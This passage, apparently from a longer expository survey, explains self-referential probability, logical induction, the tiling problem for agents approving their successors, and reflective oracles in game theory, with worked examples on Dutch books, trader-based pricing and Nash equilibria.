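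Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, found similar limits by starting from axioms. "Typefree" means that the probabilities apply to sentences about those same probabilities. Their basic system uses classical logic and the usual laws of probability, plus a rule that every theorem has probability 1. It becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom that an agent who is certain of A, meaning that A has probability 1, is also certain of being certain of A. It stays consistent if we instead add the converse, that an agent who is certain of being certain of A is certain of A.

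### Löb's theorem with a margin of error

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if A has a proof, then A" only when it proves A. If we replace "A has a proof" with "Prob(A) is at least 99%", the corresponding claim is false. If a theory T has an axiom saying that Prob is coherent, then T proves that Prob(0 = 1) is 0. So T also proves "if Prob(0 = 1) is at least 99%, then 0 = 1", because it proves that the "if" part is false. But T doesn't prove 0 = 1.

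The usual proof breaks at internal necessitation, the step from □L to □□L. With probabilities, this step would start from "Prob(L) is at least 99%" and conclude that Prob gives a high probability to that same claim. Approximate reflection supports only the weaker claim that Prob(L) is above 99% − ε, for any small ε we choose. The next line of the proof requires the full 99%, because the definition of L uses that threshold.

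The slack also gives the agent modest trust in itself. Suppose the agent asks how likely A is, given that Prob(A) is above 99%. If the real P(A) is above 99%, the agent is already certain of the condition, so the answer is P(A), as it should be. If P(A) is below 99%, the agent gives the condition probability 0, so the conditional probability is undefined. This trust can fail only when P(A) is exactly at the threshold. For example, the probability of W given that Prob(W) is at least 30% is 0, because the condition contradicts W.

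This is much less than a parent needs to approve a successor. It covers one sentence at a time, and only the agent's present probabilities, whereas a successor will have learned things its parent doesn't know. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges this limitation, and when it appeared, nobody had worked out whether a self-modifying agent could use the theory to get past the Löbian obstacle.

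The old obstacle also returns when the agent connects its probabilities with proofs. If a system extending the axioms of Cieśliński and colleagues could prove the general statement that whatever it proves has probability 1, it would also prove that it can't prove 0 = 1, because it already proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0. By Gödel's second theorem, the system would then be inconsistent. Cieśliński and colleagues left open whether a consistent system could instead prove that each sentence has probability 1 conditional on the system's proving it (where the condition has positive probability). Such a system would have to give its own inconsistency probability 0, since 0 = 1 has probability 0 under any condition with positive probability.

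### No program can compute coherent probabilities

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no program can compute a coherent assignment over PA, even if it only has to approximate each probability to whatever precision we ask for. The proof needs more than the fact that no program can decide which sentences are theorems. A coherent assignment may give probability 1 to sentences that aren't theorems, so computing it wouldn't obviously settle which sentences are.

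Their proof uses the probabilities to build a complete theory. Suppose a program could compute a coherent P. It could then go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order. At each stage, let C be the conjunction of everything accepted so far, and suppose that P(C) is positive. For the next sentence A, the probabilities of "C and A" and "C and not A" add up to P(C), so at least one of them is positive. The program approximates both with increasing precision until it establishes that one is above 0, and then accepts A or "not A" accordingly.

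The accepted sentences decide every question in arithmetic. They are consistent with PA, because PA can't refute a conjunction that has positive probability. We would therefore have a program that lists a complete, consistent extension of PA, but Rosser's version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out such a program.

One-sided estimates don't help either. If a program could approach every P(A) from below, it could also approach P(A) from above by approaching P(not A) from below and subtracting from 1. With both bounds, it could compute P.

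Coherent assignments can, however, be limit computable. One construction starts with PA and goes through the sentences in order, adding each one if it is consistent with what has already been accepted and adding its negation otherwise. A program can guess that each sentence is consistent and revise the guess if it finds a contradiction. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get 0. An agent with these probabilities could never learn by conditioning, but Mercier and colleagues show that a weighted average of several such assignments, each built from different assumptions about the observable world, does change with evidence.

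Outer reflection need not make the task any harder. If a candidate assignment gives a theorem a probability below 1, or violates additivity or outer reflection, a program that examines close enough approximations will eventually detect the failure. The program can discard these candidates as it finds them and always output the first remaining one in some fixed order. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one assignment meets every requirement, so the outputs settle on one that does.

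Mercier and colleagues consider limit computability nearly useless in practice, because the program's current guess may be arbitrarily far from the final value and nothing indicates in which direction. Statisticians also rely on methods that are correct only in the long run, but they usually know something about how fast those methods converge.

The Gaifman condition would rule out limit-computable probabilities, even for plain arithmetic. A coherent assignment gives probability 1 to every correct equation between particular numbers and 0 to every incorrect one. Under the Gaifman condition, the probability that some number has a property depends only on the probabilities of the claim's instances. Applying this repeatedly, starting from equations, gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one 0. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment,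 but every limit-computable assignment can be defined by one. An agent that wants limit-computable probabilities must therefore accept some mismatch between general claims and their instances.

One can also require less than coherence. Mercier and colleagues suggest that an agent need not know every theorem, as long as it can conclude B once it has learned A and "if A, then B". Logical induction produces ordinary computable probabilities by letting them be incoherent at every finite stage.

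### Betting on one's own probabilities

A coherent agent is safe from Dutch books in the usual sense. For any set of bets it accepts, there is at least one model of T in which it doesn't lose. But this guarantee assumes that the prices don't affect which sentences are true, and the prices do affect whether sentences like W are true.

Campbell-Moore uses the sentence π, "The probability of π is less than 1/2". If the agent's price for a $1 ticket on π is 50 cents or more, π is false, and a bookmaker can sell the agent a ticket that won't pay. If the price is below 50 cents, π is true, and the bookmaker can buy the ticket from the agent and collect $1. The agent loses at least 50 cents either way, and the bookmaker needs no inside information, because the price determines whether π is true.

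Suppose the bookmaker trades one ticket on π and one on ¬π, choosing each time whether to buy or sell:

| Price of π | Price of ¬π | π is | Agent's loss on the two tickets | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | 60 cents | true | $1.20 | 0.72 |
| 50 cents | 50 cents | false | $1.00 | 0.50 |
| 50 cents | $1.00 | false | $0.50 | 0.25 |

The squared error, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the sum of the squared differences between the agent's probabilities and the truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The pair of probabilities in the last row violates the laws of probability, but it does better on both measures than any coherent pair.

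According to Campbell-Moore, Michael Caie argued in 2013 and 2014 that the standard arguments for obeying the probability axioms, based on accuracy, Dutch books and calibration, all need revision once self-reference is possible, and that the revised arguments no longer support the axioms. Calibration means roughly that a person's confidence in claims of some type matches how often such claims are true (Mahtani 2014, *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*). Caie also pointed out that the axioms conflict with perfect introspection. An agent that knew its probability for π exactly would be certain either that π is true or that it is false, and neither certainty is compatible with its probability.

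In a 2015 reply summarised on PhilPeople, Campbell-Moore argues that the axioms aren't to blame for the failure of introspection, since an agent that followed Caie's revised accuracy criterion would also fail to be introspective. The criterion also conflicts with Dutch book considerations and depends on how we measure inaccuracy. At the prices in the last row of the table, the two tickets cost $1.50 together, but only one of them pays out $1, so a bookmaker can take 50 cents from the agent without knowing anything about self-reference.

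Campbell-Moore's later thesis, *Self-referential probability* (2016), suggests that agents should not bet with their credences at all in this case. It also recommends that an agent use its current credences to judge the accuracy of any it is considering. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, similarly recommends suspending judgment about such sentences.

I find the advice not to bet reasonable for an isolated puzzle, but an agent can't always follow it, because its ordinary decisions also depend on its probabilities. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gave an example. Let H be equivalent to "Prob(H) < 0.1", so that P(H) is exactly 0.1. The agent must choose between a certain $5 and a gamble that pays $10 if H is false and nothing if H is true. The gamble is worth $9 on average by the agent's probabilities.

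However, suppose the agent judges each option by the probabilities conditional on choosing it. It can be certain that it will take the $5, while Prob gives the gamble a probability smaller than every ordinary fraction. When that probability is so small, outer reflection puts no useful limit on the probability of H conditional on gambling, so Prob can set it above 50%. The gamble then looks worth less than $5, and the agent takes the $5, as it was certain it would. Coherence and outer reflection allow this, so the agent needs some further principle to choose well.

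### Ranges instead of exact values

Campbell-Moore's own alternative applies Kripke's method to probability. An agent considers several possible worlds and gives each a weight. Sentences get truth values in stages, as in Kripke's construction, and a sentence may never get one in some worlds. "The probability of A is at least r" becomes true once the worlds where A is true have a total weight of at least r. It becomes false once the worlds where A is not false have a total weight below r.

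Suppose the agent gives equal weight to three worlds, and A is true in one, false in another and undecided in the third. Then it is true that A's probability is at least 30%, false that it is at least 70%, and undecided whether it is at least 50%. We can say only that the probability lies between one third and two thirds. For the sentence π, the range can be as wide as 0 to 1, which leaves the agent with no price at which to bet.

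The final step returns to classical logic by treating "true" and "has probability at least r" as not applying wherever the stages left the question open. Introspection is then consistent if we state it using truth: if it is true that A has probability at least r, the agent is certain that it does. Neither "π has probability at least 1/2" nor its negation is true in this sense, so the principle doesn't apply to π and the contradiction doesn't arise. The construction also satisfies a suitable version of the Gaifman condition, provided the weights on the worlds are countably additive.

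The drawback is that the set of true sentences in Campbell-Moore's language isn't even limit computable, because the language includes Kripke's truth predicate for arithmetic, which already has this problem. The accompanying axioms are complete only with a rule that lets us infer a universal claim from infinitely many premises, one for each number.

*Paradox and Belief* (Caie 2011) had earlier proposed keeping both introspection and the probability axioms by giving up classical logic for claims about belief. The claim that an agent's credence in π is below 1/2 can then lack a classical truth value. Caie argues that anyone who rejects classical logic because of the liar should accept this too. The proposal fits best with a holistic theory of the mind, in which a single overall state accounts for all of an agent's beliefs, and it may conflict with theories on which each belief is a separate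 internal state. A program that stores a number for each sentence is hard to describe this way, because its number for π either is or isn't below 1/2.

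## Computable beliefs that no cheap betting strategy can exploit

A coherent agent gives probability 1 to every theorem, including those nobody has proved yet, and no program can compute coherent probabilities for Peano arithmetic (PA). But someone who hasn't worked out the 87,653rd digit of π can reasonably think there is a 10% chance that it is a 7, even though the definition of π determines the digit. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a weaker version of the Dutch book test as the standard for whether such guesses are reasonable.

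A bookmaker who knows a theorem that the agent doesn't know can always win money from it. Logical induction therefore considers only betting strategies that a program can work out quickly. A logical inductor is a sequence of probabilities, revised daily, that no such strategy can exploit, and there is a known program that produces one. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents the idea as a way to give degrees of belief to agents that search for proofs. Without them, such an agent either finds a proof within its budget or learns nothing.

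### Prices, proofs and traders

On day n, the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(A), between $0 and $1, at which it must buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence A is true. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems. By day n, it might have output every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that writes a set of orders for each day. Its running time on day n must be at most some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³ steps. Its orders may depend on the prices up to that day, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

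On day n, we value a trader's tickets under every assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems published so far and the rules for "not", "and" and "or". A trader exploits the market if its losses stay within one fixed limit across all days and all such assignments, but its gains have no limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits it.

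For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one ticket a day. The trader's possible losses grow until the process outputs the theorem. After that, the trader gains 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from tickets that never pay out. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. Ten tickets on A at 20 cents and ten on B at 30 cents cost $5 altogether. Once the process publishes "A or B", the tickets are worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment.

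### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm starts from a list of all traders. A program can produce this list by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit. Trader k joins the market on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any day.

The algorithm then caps the traders' losses. For each trader and each whole number b, it runs a copy of the trader that shrinks any order that could take the copy's total losses past b dollars. It merges all the copies into one large trader, the firm, in which the copy of trader k with budget b has a weight of 2^−(k+b). With these weights, the firm can lose at most $2 in total.

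Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm can't gain. Take any list of prices V for the sentences the firm wants to trade today, and adjust each one:

V′(A) = V(A) + (tickets on A that the firm buys at prices V), cut off at 0 and 1.

A sale counts as a negative purchase. The firm's orders change continuously with the prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys a ticket only if it costs $1 and sells one only if it costs nothing. The firm can't profit from either trade, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

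The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds a list at which the firm can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n. The firm can therefore gain at most $1 in total.

Suppose trader k exploited these prices. Its losses have a limit, so with a large enough budget b the cap never affects its orders, and the copy with that budget makes unlimited profits. The other copies together can't lose more than $2, so the firm would make unlimited profits too, which is impossible. The same arithmetic shows that the copy with budget b can never make more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

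### What the prices learn

Most theorems about logical inductors are proved by showing that if the prices lacked some good property, a trader could exploit its absence.

The price of each sentence A converges to a limit, P∞(A) = lim Pₙ(A). If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices are also coherent. For instance, if PA proved A but P∞(A) were only 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a ticket every day.

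Pricing theorems correctly in the long run would be easy on its own. A program could price every sentence at 0 until it found a proof, and at $1 from then on. Logical inductors do better because they also learn patterns before the proofs arrive. If φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on are theorems that some polynomial-time program can write down in order, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

Some programs always output 0, 1 or 2, although PA can't prove this for all inputs at once. For one such program, let φₙ be the claim that it outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Running the program on input n yields a PA proof of φₙ, but the run might take 2ⁿ days. Even so, the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows. If it kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could buy one ticket, wait for the proof, collect the profit and start again, never risking more than $1.

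The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" also eventually add up to nearly $1, even while no one knows which is true. If very late digits of π look random to every trader, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

PA proves each instance of Goodstein's theorem, a universal claim, but not the theorem itself. An inductor over PA comes to price the instances near $1, while its price for the theorem converges to a lower value. To see why, let B be the theorem's negation, which PA can't refute. A trader with $1 buys a ticket on B when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. If the price converged to 0, the trader would collect unlimited tickets on a sentence that the deductive process never rules out, and so would exploit the inductor. The limiting price P∞(B) is therefore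 above 0, and the limiting price of Goodstein's theorem is below 1.

PA's consistency is a similar case. If PA is consistent, then for each n, PA proves that no proof of at most n characters leads to 0 = 1, and the prices of these statements approach $1. The same holds for proofs of at most 2ⁿ characters, and for stronger consistent theories such as standard set theory. But the price of the full statement that PA is consistent converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1. The bounded statements still let an agent with these beliefs come to rely on set theory for proofs of any practical length, which an agent that demands a general proof of soundness can't do.

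### A bet on today's price

Campbell-Moore's sentence π has a daily version, χₙ, which PA proves equivalent to "Pₙ(χₙ) < 1/2". The bookmaker's strategy against π, buying below 50 cents and selling otherwise, would also win at least 50 cents a day on χₙ. But traders can't use it, because their orders must vary continuously with the price, and this strategy switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents.

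A permitted trader might buy one ticket at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and vary its order linearly between those prices. It trades nothing at 50 cents, and at 49.99 cents it buys a hundredth of a ticket and gains half a cent. If the price is within 2^−n cents of 50 on day n, the trader's total profit over all days is only about 50 cents.

The price of χₙ must sometimes land just below 50 cents and sometimes at or just above it. If it stayed at 50 cents, χₙ would be false every day and a trader could profit by always selling. If the proportion of days on which χₙ is true converges, it converges to one half. For a trader that can't respond sharply to tiny differences in price, χₙ is like a fair coin toss, and Pₙ(χₙ) → 1/2.

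A logical inductor also learns its own current prices, with some blur at the edges. For any quickly computable sequence of sentences Aₙ, any fractions a and b, and any small margin δ:

- On days when Pₙ(Aₙ) lies between a + δ and b − δ, the price of "a < Pₙ(Aₙ) < b" approaches $1.
- On days when Pₙ(Aₙ) is below a − δ or above b + δ, that price approaches 0.

This resembles outer reflection, except that the agent becomes nearly certain of its probabilities over time instead of being certain of them from the start.

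A real bookmaker need not obey the continuity rule. One that can read the exact price of χₙ before betting wins about 50 cents a day by comparing that price with 50 cents, which takes almost no computing power. The criterion doesn't cover this strategy, so an agent that could face such a bookmaker would need some other reason to refuse the bet.

### Trust in tomorrow's price

The inductor's prices also imply an expected value, written Eₙ, for any quantity that PA can define, including its own later prices. If f(n) is a later day, such as 2n or 2ⁿ, then

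Pₙ(Aₙ) − Eₙ[P_f(n)(Aₙ)] → 0.

Suppose the agent thinks that more calculation is equally likely to move its probability for A to 90% or to 30%. Its current probability should then be close to the average, 60%. If it were 50%, a trader could buy tickets on A, bet against the later price being 90%, and profit by closing both positions once the later price is known.

The self-trust theorem goes further. Roughly, if the agent supposes that its later probability for A will be above p, it now gives A a probability of at least about p. The exact statement uses a weight w that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the later price rises from p to p + δ:

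Eₙ[w × (1 if Aₙ is true, otherwise 0)] ≥ p × Eₙ[w] − (an error that tends to 0).

A sharp cut-off would fail for a sentence equivalent to "my later price for this sentence is below p", because a later price above p would show that the sentence is false. With the gradual weight, the later price ends up so close to p that w is almost 0, which makes both sides of the inequality almost 0 too.

This is the closest analogue of the soundness schema in logical induction. Unlike PA, an inductor can defer to its later judgment on sentences it hasn't settled. But it does so only approximately, and the error on any given day may be large.

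### No coherence today and no deadline

The price list for any single day is computable, so it can't be coherent. In the algorithm, sentences that the firm hasn't yet traded have a price of 0. A bookmaker could therefore get tickets on such a sentence and its negation for free, and one of them would pay $1. The criterion puts little constraint on the prices for any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if we set every price on day 23 to 0, the sequence would still be a logical inductor.

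The theorems also don't give a usable deadline for prices to settle. If a program could name, for every sentence and margin of error, a day after which the price stays within that margin of its limit, we could run the inductor until that day and compute a coherent assignment, which is impossible. The bound on the agent's losses is too large to be useful as well. For trader number 100 with a $1 budget, the algorithm's bound is 3 × 2¹⁰¹ dollars, or about 8 × 10³⁰, so an agent with ordinary savings could go bankrupt long before its prices improved.

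Mercier and colleagues (2026) show how much of this is unavoidable. They start from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's two demands on an inductive logic, a system that assigns probabilities to hypotheses. Its language should be rich enough for science, and its probabilities should be accessible. In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed a system whose variables range only over the ordinary whole numbers. Mercier and colleagues prove that this natural assumption already implies the Gaifman condition, so no arithmetical formula can define the resulting probabilities.

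Gaifman and Snir's remedy was to require definable probabilities only for simple empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves out the arithmetic that the richer language was supposed to provide. P∞ only has to respect what PA proves, so it can be limit computable, which is the best any coherent assignment over PA can do.

They don't discuss logical induction, but they end by asking for a computable probability function that "in some sense, learns *logically*". The daily prices Pₙ fit this description. Their complaint that limit-computable probabilities come with no rate of convergence also applies to P∞, although the daily prices come to reflect many patterns long before the proofs appear.

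The algorithm is also slow. An exhaustive search for the prices of 20 sentences, to the nearest cent, would have to consider about 10⁴⁰ combinations, and the algorithm must price more sentences more finely as the days pass. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

A better search couldn't remove the problem entirely, because no logical inductor over PA can run in polynomial time. If one did, another program could quickly compute Pₙ(χₙ) and write down whichever of χₙ and "not χₙ" is true. These sentences would all be theorems, so their prices would have to approach $1. But χₙ costs less than 50 cents whenever it is true. When it is false, it costs at least 50 cents, so its negation can't cost much more than 50 cents, because the two prices must add up to about $1. An inductor must therefore be slower than the traders that it must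 keep from exploiting it. A stricter time limit on the traders would allow a faster inductor, but it would learn fewer patterns.

### Why approving a successor is harder

An agent can trust its later probabilities more easily than its later decisions, because approving a successor requires comparing actions, one of which is handing control to another program. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an index of posts on the subject, lists two 2018 attempts to prove that agents built on logical inductors would approve of their later selves.

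One limited result concerns an agent that chooses between two actions each day and can consider replacing its next few choices with a list of actions produced by a polynomial-time program. Under strong assumptions, the expected advantage of doing so eventually shrinks to zero or less. But the result covers only a fixed number of steps, because each step adds an error and the errors may not shrink fast enough to keep their total small as the number of steps grows. The agent must also be able to work out the alternative actions in advance, which rules out the successors most worth building.

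The agent also gets little evidence about actions it rarely takes. Suppose it gives a 0.1% probability to rewriting itself and a 0.05% probability to rewriting itself successfully. The implied chance that a rewrite succeeds is 50%. If the second figure is off by up to 0.03 percentage points, the true chance could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Small pricing errors can decide whether the agent rewrites itself, even when no trader can use them to make unlimited money.

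*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* describes an incentive to hand over control even when the environment treats all designs fairly. For example, a robot might have to perform a dance whose steps a program can generate. If the robot could predict the program's next move, it could copy that move without handing over control. If it can't, "do whatever the program does" may look better than any move it can name. The proposed proof also needs a form of trust in future beliefs that its author calls "emphatically false in general". A special condition would make it workable, but the author wasn't sure that logical inductors meet it.

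Demski and colleagues began instead with agents that have coherent probabilities and know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. These agents follow updateless decision theory, so in each situation they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning anything. Suppose such an agent can rewrite its response to one later situation. Rewriting is equivalent to taking a harmless action now and giving the new response later. The agent has no reason to rewrite if it expects its later choice to be at least as good as any response it could write in now.

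The proof depends heavily on that expectation. The agent must know how good its choice will be, even if it doesn't know what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

Logical inductors fit this framework badly. An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and an inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The agent also has to consider every state of belief it might reach, but listing all of an inductor's prices on a given day takes a sentence far longer than any it has priced by then. Sam Eisenstat proposed a modified inductor that handles these long sentences consistently, so that its price changes become ordinary Bayesian updates. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would lead to a theorem about approving successors. Earlier work by Demski and Martín Soto on an updateless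 inductor had not produced such a theorem.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to extend their proof to agents that don't know all the consequences of their beliefs. It first shows that if the agent underrates its own later choice by at most ε, rewriting itself can look at most ε better than leaving itself alone. It then argues that the average error tends to zero over time, provided that the agent's estimates come to match the true values of its actions, which is a large assumption. The average can also tend to zero while serious errors still happen at longer and longer intervals, and a single mistaken rewrite may be permanent. Demski and colleagues expect some limits on self-modification to remain, since an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is if its consequences never end.

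## Oracles that answer questions about programs that use them

A logical inductor learns only gradually how another agent behaves. Two agents can't speed this up by simulating each other, because neither program would ever finish. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program eventually stops, doesn't solve the problem, because it can't in general predict programs that consult it.

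*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a different imaginary device, which answers questions about programs that consult it. The idea came from the probabilistic truth predicate. Both avoid paradox by being slightly inexact, and the device does so by answering some questions at random.

### Random answers at the threshold

Let M be a program that can toss coins and consult the oracle O, and that stops with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1. A query consists of M and a fraction p, and it asks, "Does M return 1 with probability above p?" The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

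- If M returns 1 with probability above p, O answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability below p, O answers 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. The two answers need not be equally likely, but the odds must be the same every time a program makes that query, and separate answers are independent. An answer of 1 therefore means that the probability is at least p, and an answer of 0 means that it is at most p.

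A program C can query the oracle about whether C itself returns 1 with probability above 0.5, then return the opposite of the answer. C can contain its own description, by a construction much like the diagonal lemma. If the oracle answers 1 with probability r, C returns 1 with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, so r would be 1 and 1 − r would be 0. If 1 − r were below 0.5, r would be 0 and 1 − r would be 1. The only consistent value is r = 0.5, so the oracle answers 0 or 1 at random with equal probability.

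If we change the threshold to 0.3, then by the same argument 1 − r must be exactly 0.3, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7. C then returns 1 on 30% of its runs, the only value at which the oracle may answer at random.

A more complex program could query the oracle three times with the same question and return the opposite of the majority answer. With a threshold of 0.3, the oracle would answer 1 about 64% of the time. This produces a majority of 1s 70% of the time, so the program returns 1 the other 30% of the time, which matches the threshold.

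The oracle's answers are definite away from the threshold. If a program asks whether C returns 1 with probability above 0.29, the answer is always 1, and for 0.31 it is always 0. A program can find any such probability to within a thousandth in ten queries by halving the range each time. But it has no general way to check that a probability is exactly 0.3.

### Why consistent answers exist

Fallenstein and colleagues' existence proof uses the same fixed-point theorem as the proof for outer reflection. It starts with a table that gives each query a probability of the answer 1, and each program a probability of returning 1. The entries can be any numbers from 0 to 1, so they may contradict one another. Two rules then say how to revise the table:

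- A query's new entry is 1 if the program's old entry is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 will do.
- A program's new entry comes from looking one step ahead. If the program tosses a fair coin, for example, the new entry is the average of the old entries for the two states it could reach. If it consults the oracle, the average is weighted by the query's old entry.

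Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some table is among its own permitted revisions, and such a table describes a reflective oracle. The theorem requires the permitted revisions to form a convex set, so the oracle must be able to answer at random. If it could not randomize at the threshold, the only permitted entries there would be 0 and 1, and no table would be consistent for the contrary program.

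The proof also covers programs that may run forever. Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 40%, returns 0 with probability 40%, and runs forever with probability 20%. A consistent table may give it any value from 0.4 to 0.6, which amounts to dividing the last 20% between the two outputs in any proportion.

### Agents that make a single query

Suppose an agent must choose between actions 0 and 1. It has a world program W that returns the outcome of each action, and a utility function u that scores outcomes from 0 to 1. Let E be a program that returns 1 with probability

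(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2.

This probability is above 1/2 if action 1 has the higher expected utility, and below 1/2 if action 0 does. The agent asks the oracle whether E returns 1 with probability above 1/2, then takes action 1 if the oracle answers 1 and action 0 if it answers 0. If action 0 earns $20 (utility 1) and action 1 earns $15 (utility 0.75), E returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20.

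The world program may contain other agents of the same kind. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins otherwise. If both players were deterministic programs that could predict each other perfectly, the one about to lose would switch, so no pair of choices would be stable.

Let 1 stand for heads, and let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the first player's E returns 1 with probability y, and the second player's E returns 1 with probability 1 − x. So the first player is in effect asking whether the second is more likely to choose heads than tails, and the second is asking whether the first is more likely to choose tails than heads.

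If y were above 1/2, the first player would always choose heads. The second would then always choose tails, making y equal to 0. If y were below 1/2, their choices would reverse, making y equal to 1. So y is 1/2, and similar reasoning shows that x is too. Each player chooses at random because the oracle answers the player's query at random.

This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their queries reflectively. Conversely, for a finite set of n queries whose programs consult the oracle only about that set, and at most B times each, they constructed a game with n(2B + 1) players in which any equilibrium supplies suitable answers.

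### The oracle selects the equilibrium

An opponent that consults the same oracle can't use it to outguess such an agent at matching pennies. The opponent can learn that the agent chooses heads half the time, but its own queries don't reveal the answer the agent will get. In other games, a best response to the other players can still leave everyone badly off.

Suppose two agents each choose A or B. They get $1 each if both choose A, $10 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Both choosing A is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switched to B alone would get nothing, and both choosing B is another. In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses B with probability 1/11 and expects about 91 cents.

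For every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. So whoever supplied the oracle could limit these agents to 91 cents each without changing their programs, and neither agent would find an action that earned it more.

The agents must also share the oracle. If they have different oracles but each wrongly assumes the other's is the same as its own, both get nothing when one oracle leads to A and the other to B. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

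Some games have only a bad equilibrium. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get $2 each and two who defect get $1 each. If only one defects, that player gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays $1 more whatever the other player does, so two agents of this kind defect under every reflective oracle, even if they are exact copies.

### Questions the oracle can leave open

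A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs return, but it can't decide arbitrary mathematical sentences. Suppose the sentence claims that every whole number has some property that a program can check, and let S be a program that checks 0, 1, 2 and so on, and returns 1 if it finds a counterexample. If there is one, the oracle must answer 1 when asked whether S returns 1 with probability above 0.5. If there isn't, S never stops and the oracle may give either answer. An answer of 0 would establish the claim, but an answer of 1 wouldn't settle it, because the oracle can give that answer whether or not a counterexample exists.

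In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved that no single program can decide which programs stop for every choice of reflective oracle. Sentences with more quantifiers, such as "for every n there is an m such that", are no easier to decide. An agent can still prove some of these sentences in Peano arithmetic (PA), but the oracle is not guaranteed to help with those that PA can neither prove nor disprove.

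But the agent may not need proofs to approve a successor. If building the successor is one of its actions, the world program can run the successor, which may consult the same oracle. The agent can then compare the result with that of another action in a single query. It relies on the oracle's answer instead of a proof that the successor's reasoning is sound, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise.

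This works only if the agent can describe the successor and its surroundings as a program that is certain to finish. For example, if each agent in an endless line leaves a button for the next one to press, the program might never finish, and the oracle could then count the outcome as a success.

### Computing the oracle's answers

No program can compute a reflective oracle, even approximately. Suppose one could calculate the probability of each answer to within 1/3. A contrary program could then use that calculation instead of asking the oracle the query about itself. It would return 0 if the calculated probability of the answer 1 was above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The program would return the same thing on every run, so the oracle would have to answer the query with certainty. The estimate would be close enough to identify that answer, and the program would return the opposite, making the answer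 wrong.

However, Leike and colleagues constructed a limit-computable reflective oracle. Their algorithm lists all the queries. At stage k, it guesses the answer probabilities for the first k queries, in multiples of 2^−k. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps and checks that the results so far don't contradict the guesses. It then adds another query and refines the guesses, backtracking if no refinement passes the check. Each stage has only finitely many guesses to try, and the existence of a reflective oracle guarantees that some sequence of refinements never fails. Every guess therefore settles eventually, although there is no way to tell when it has.

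Other reflective oracles aren't limit computable, as Wyeth and colleagues point out. An oracle can assign any probability of returning 1 to a program that never stops. Its answers about such programs could therefore encode any infinite sequence of digits, including one that no program can approach in the limit.

An ordinary program can compute the answers if we restrict the queries enough. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, an online post, considers an oracle that has to be right only about programs that finish within a time limit. Limiting each program separately isn't enough, because a program with input n could simulate n steps of a long computation and, if that computation hadn't finished, ask the oracle about itself with input 2ⁿ. Writing down that input takes only about n steps, so a chain of such queries could simulate any computation that stops.

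The post therefore applies the first program's limit to the whole chain, restricting both the running time of each program and the length of each query. Only finitely many queries fit within that limit, so a program can search for consistent answers to them.

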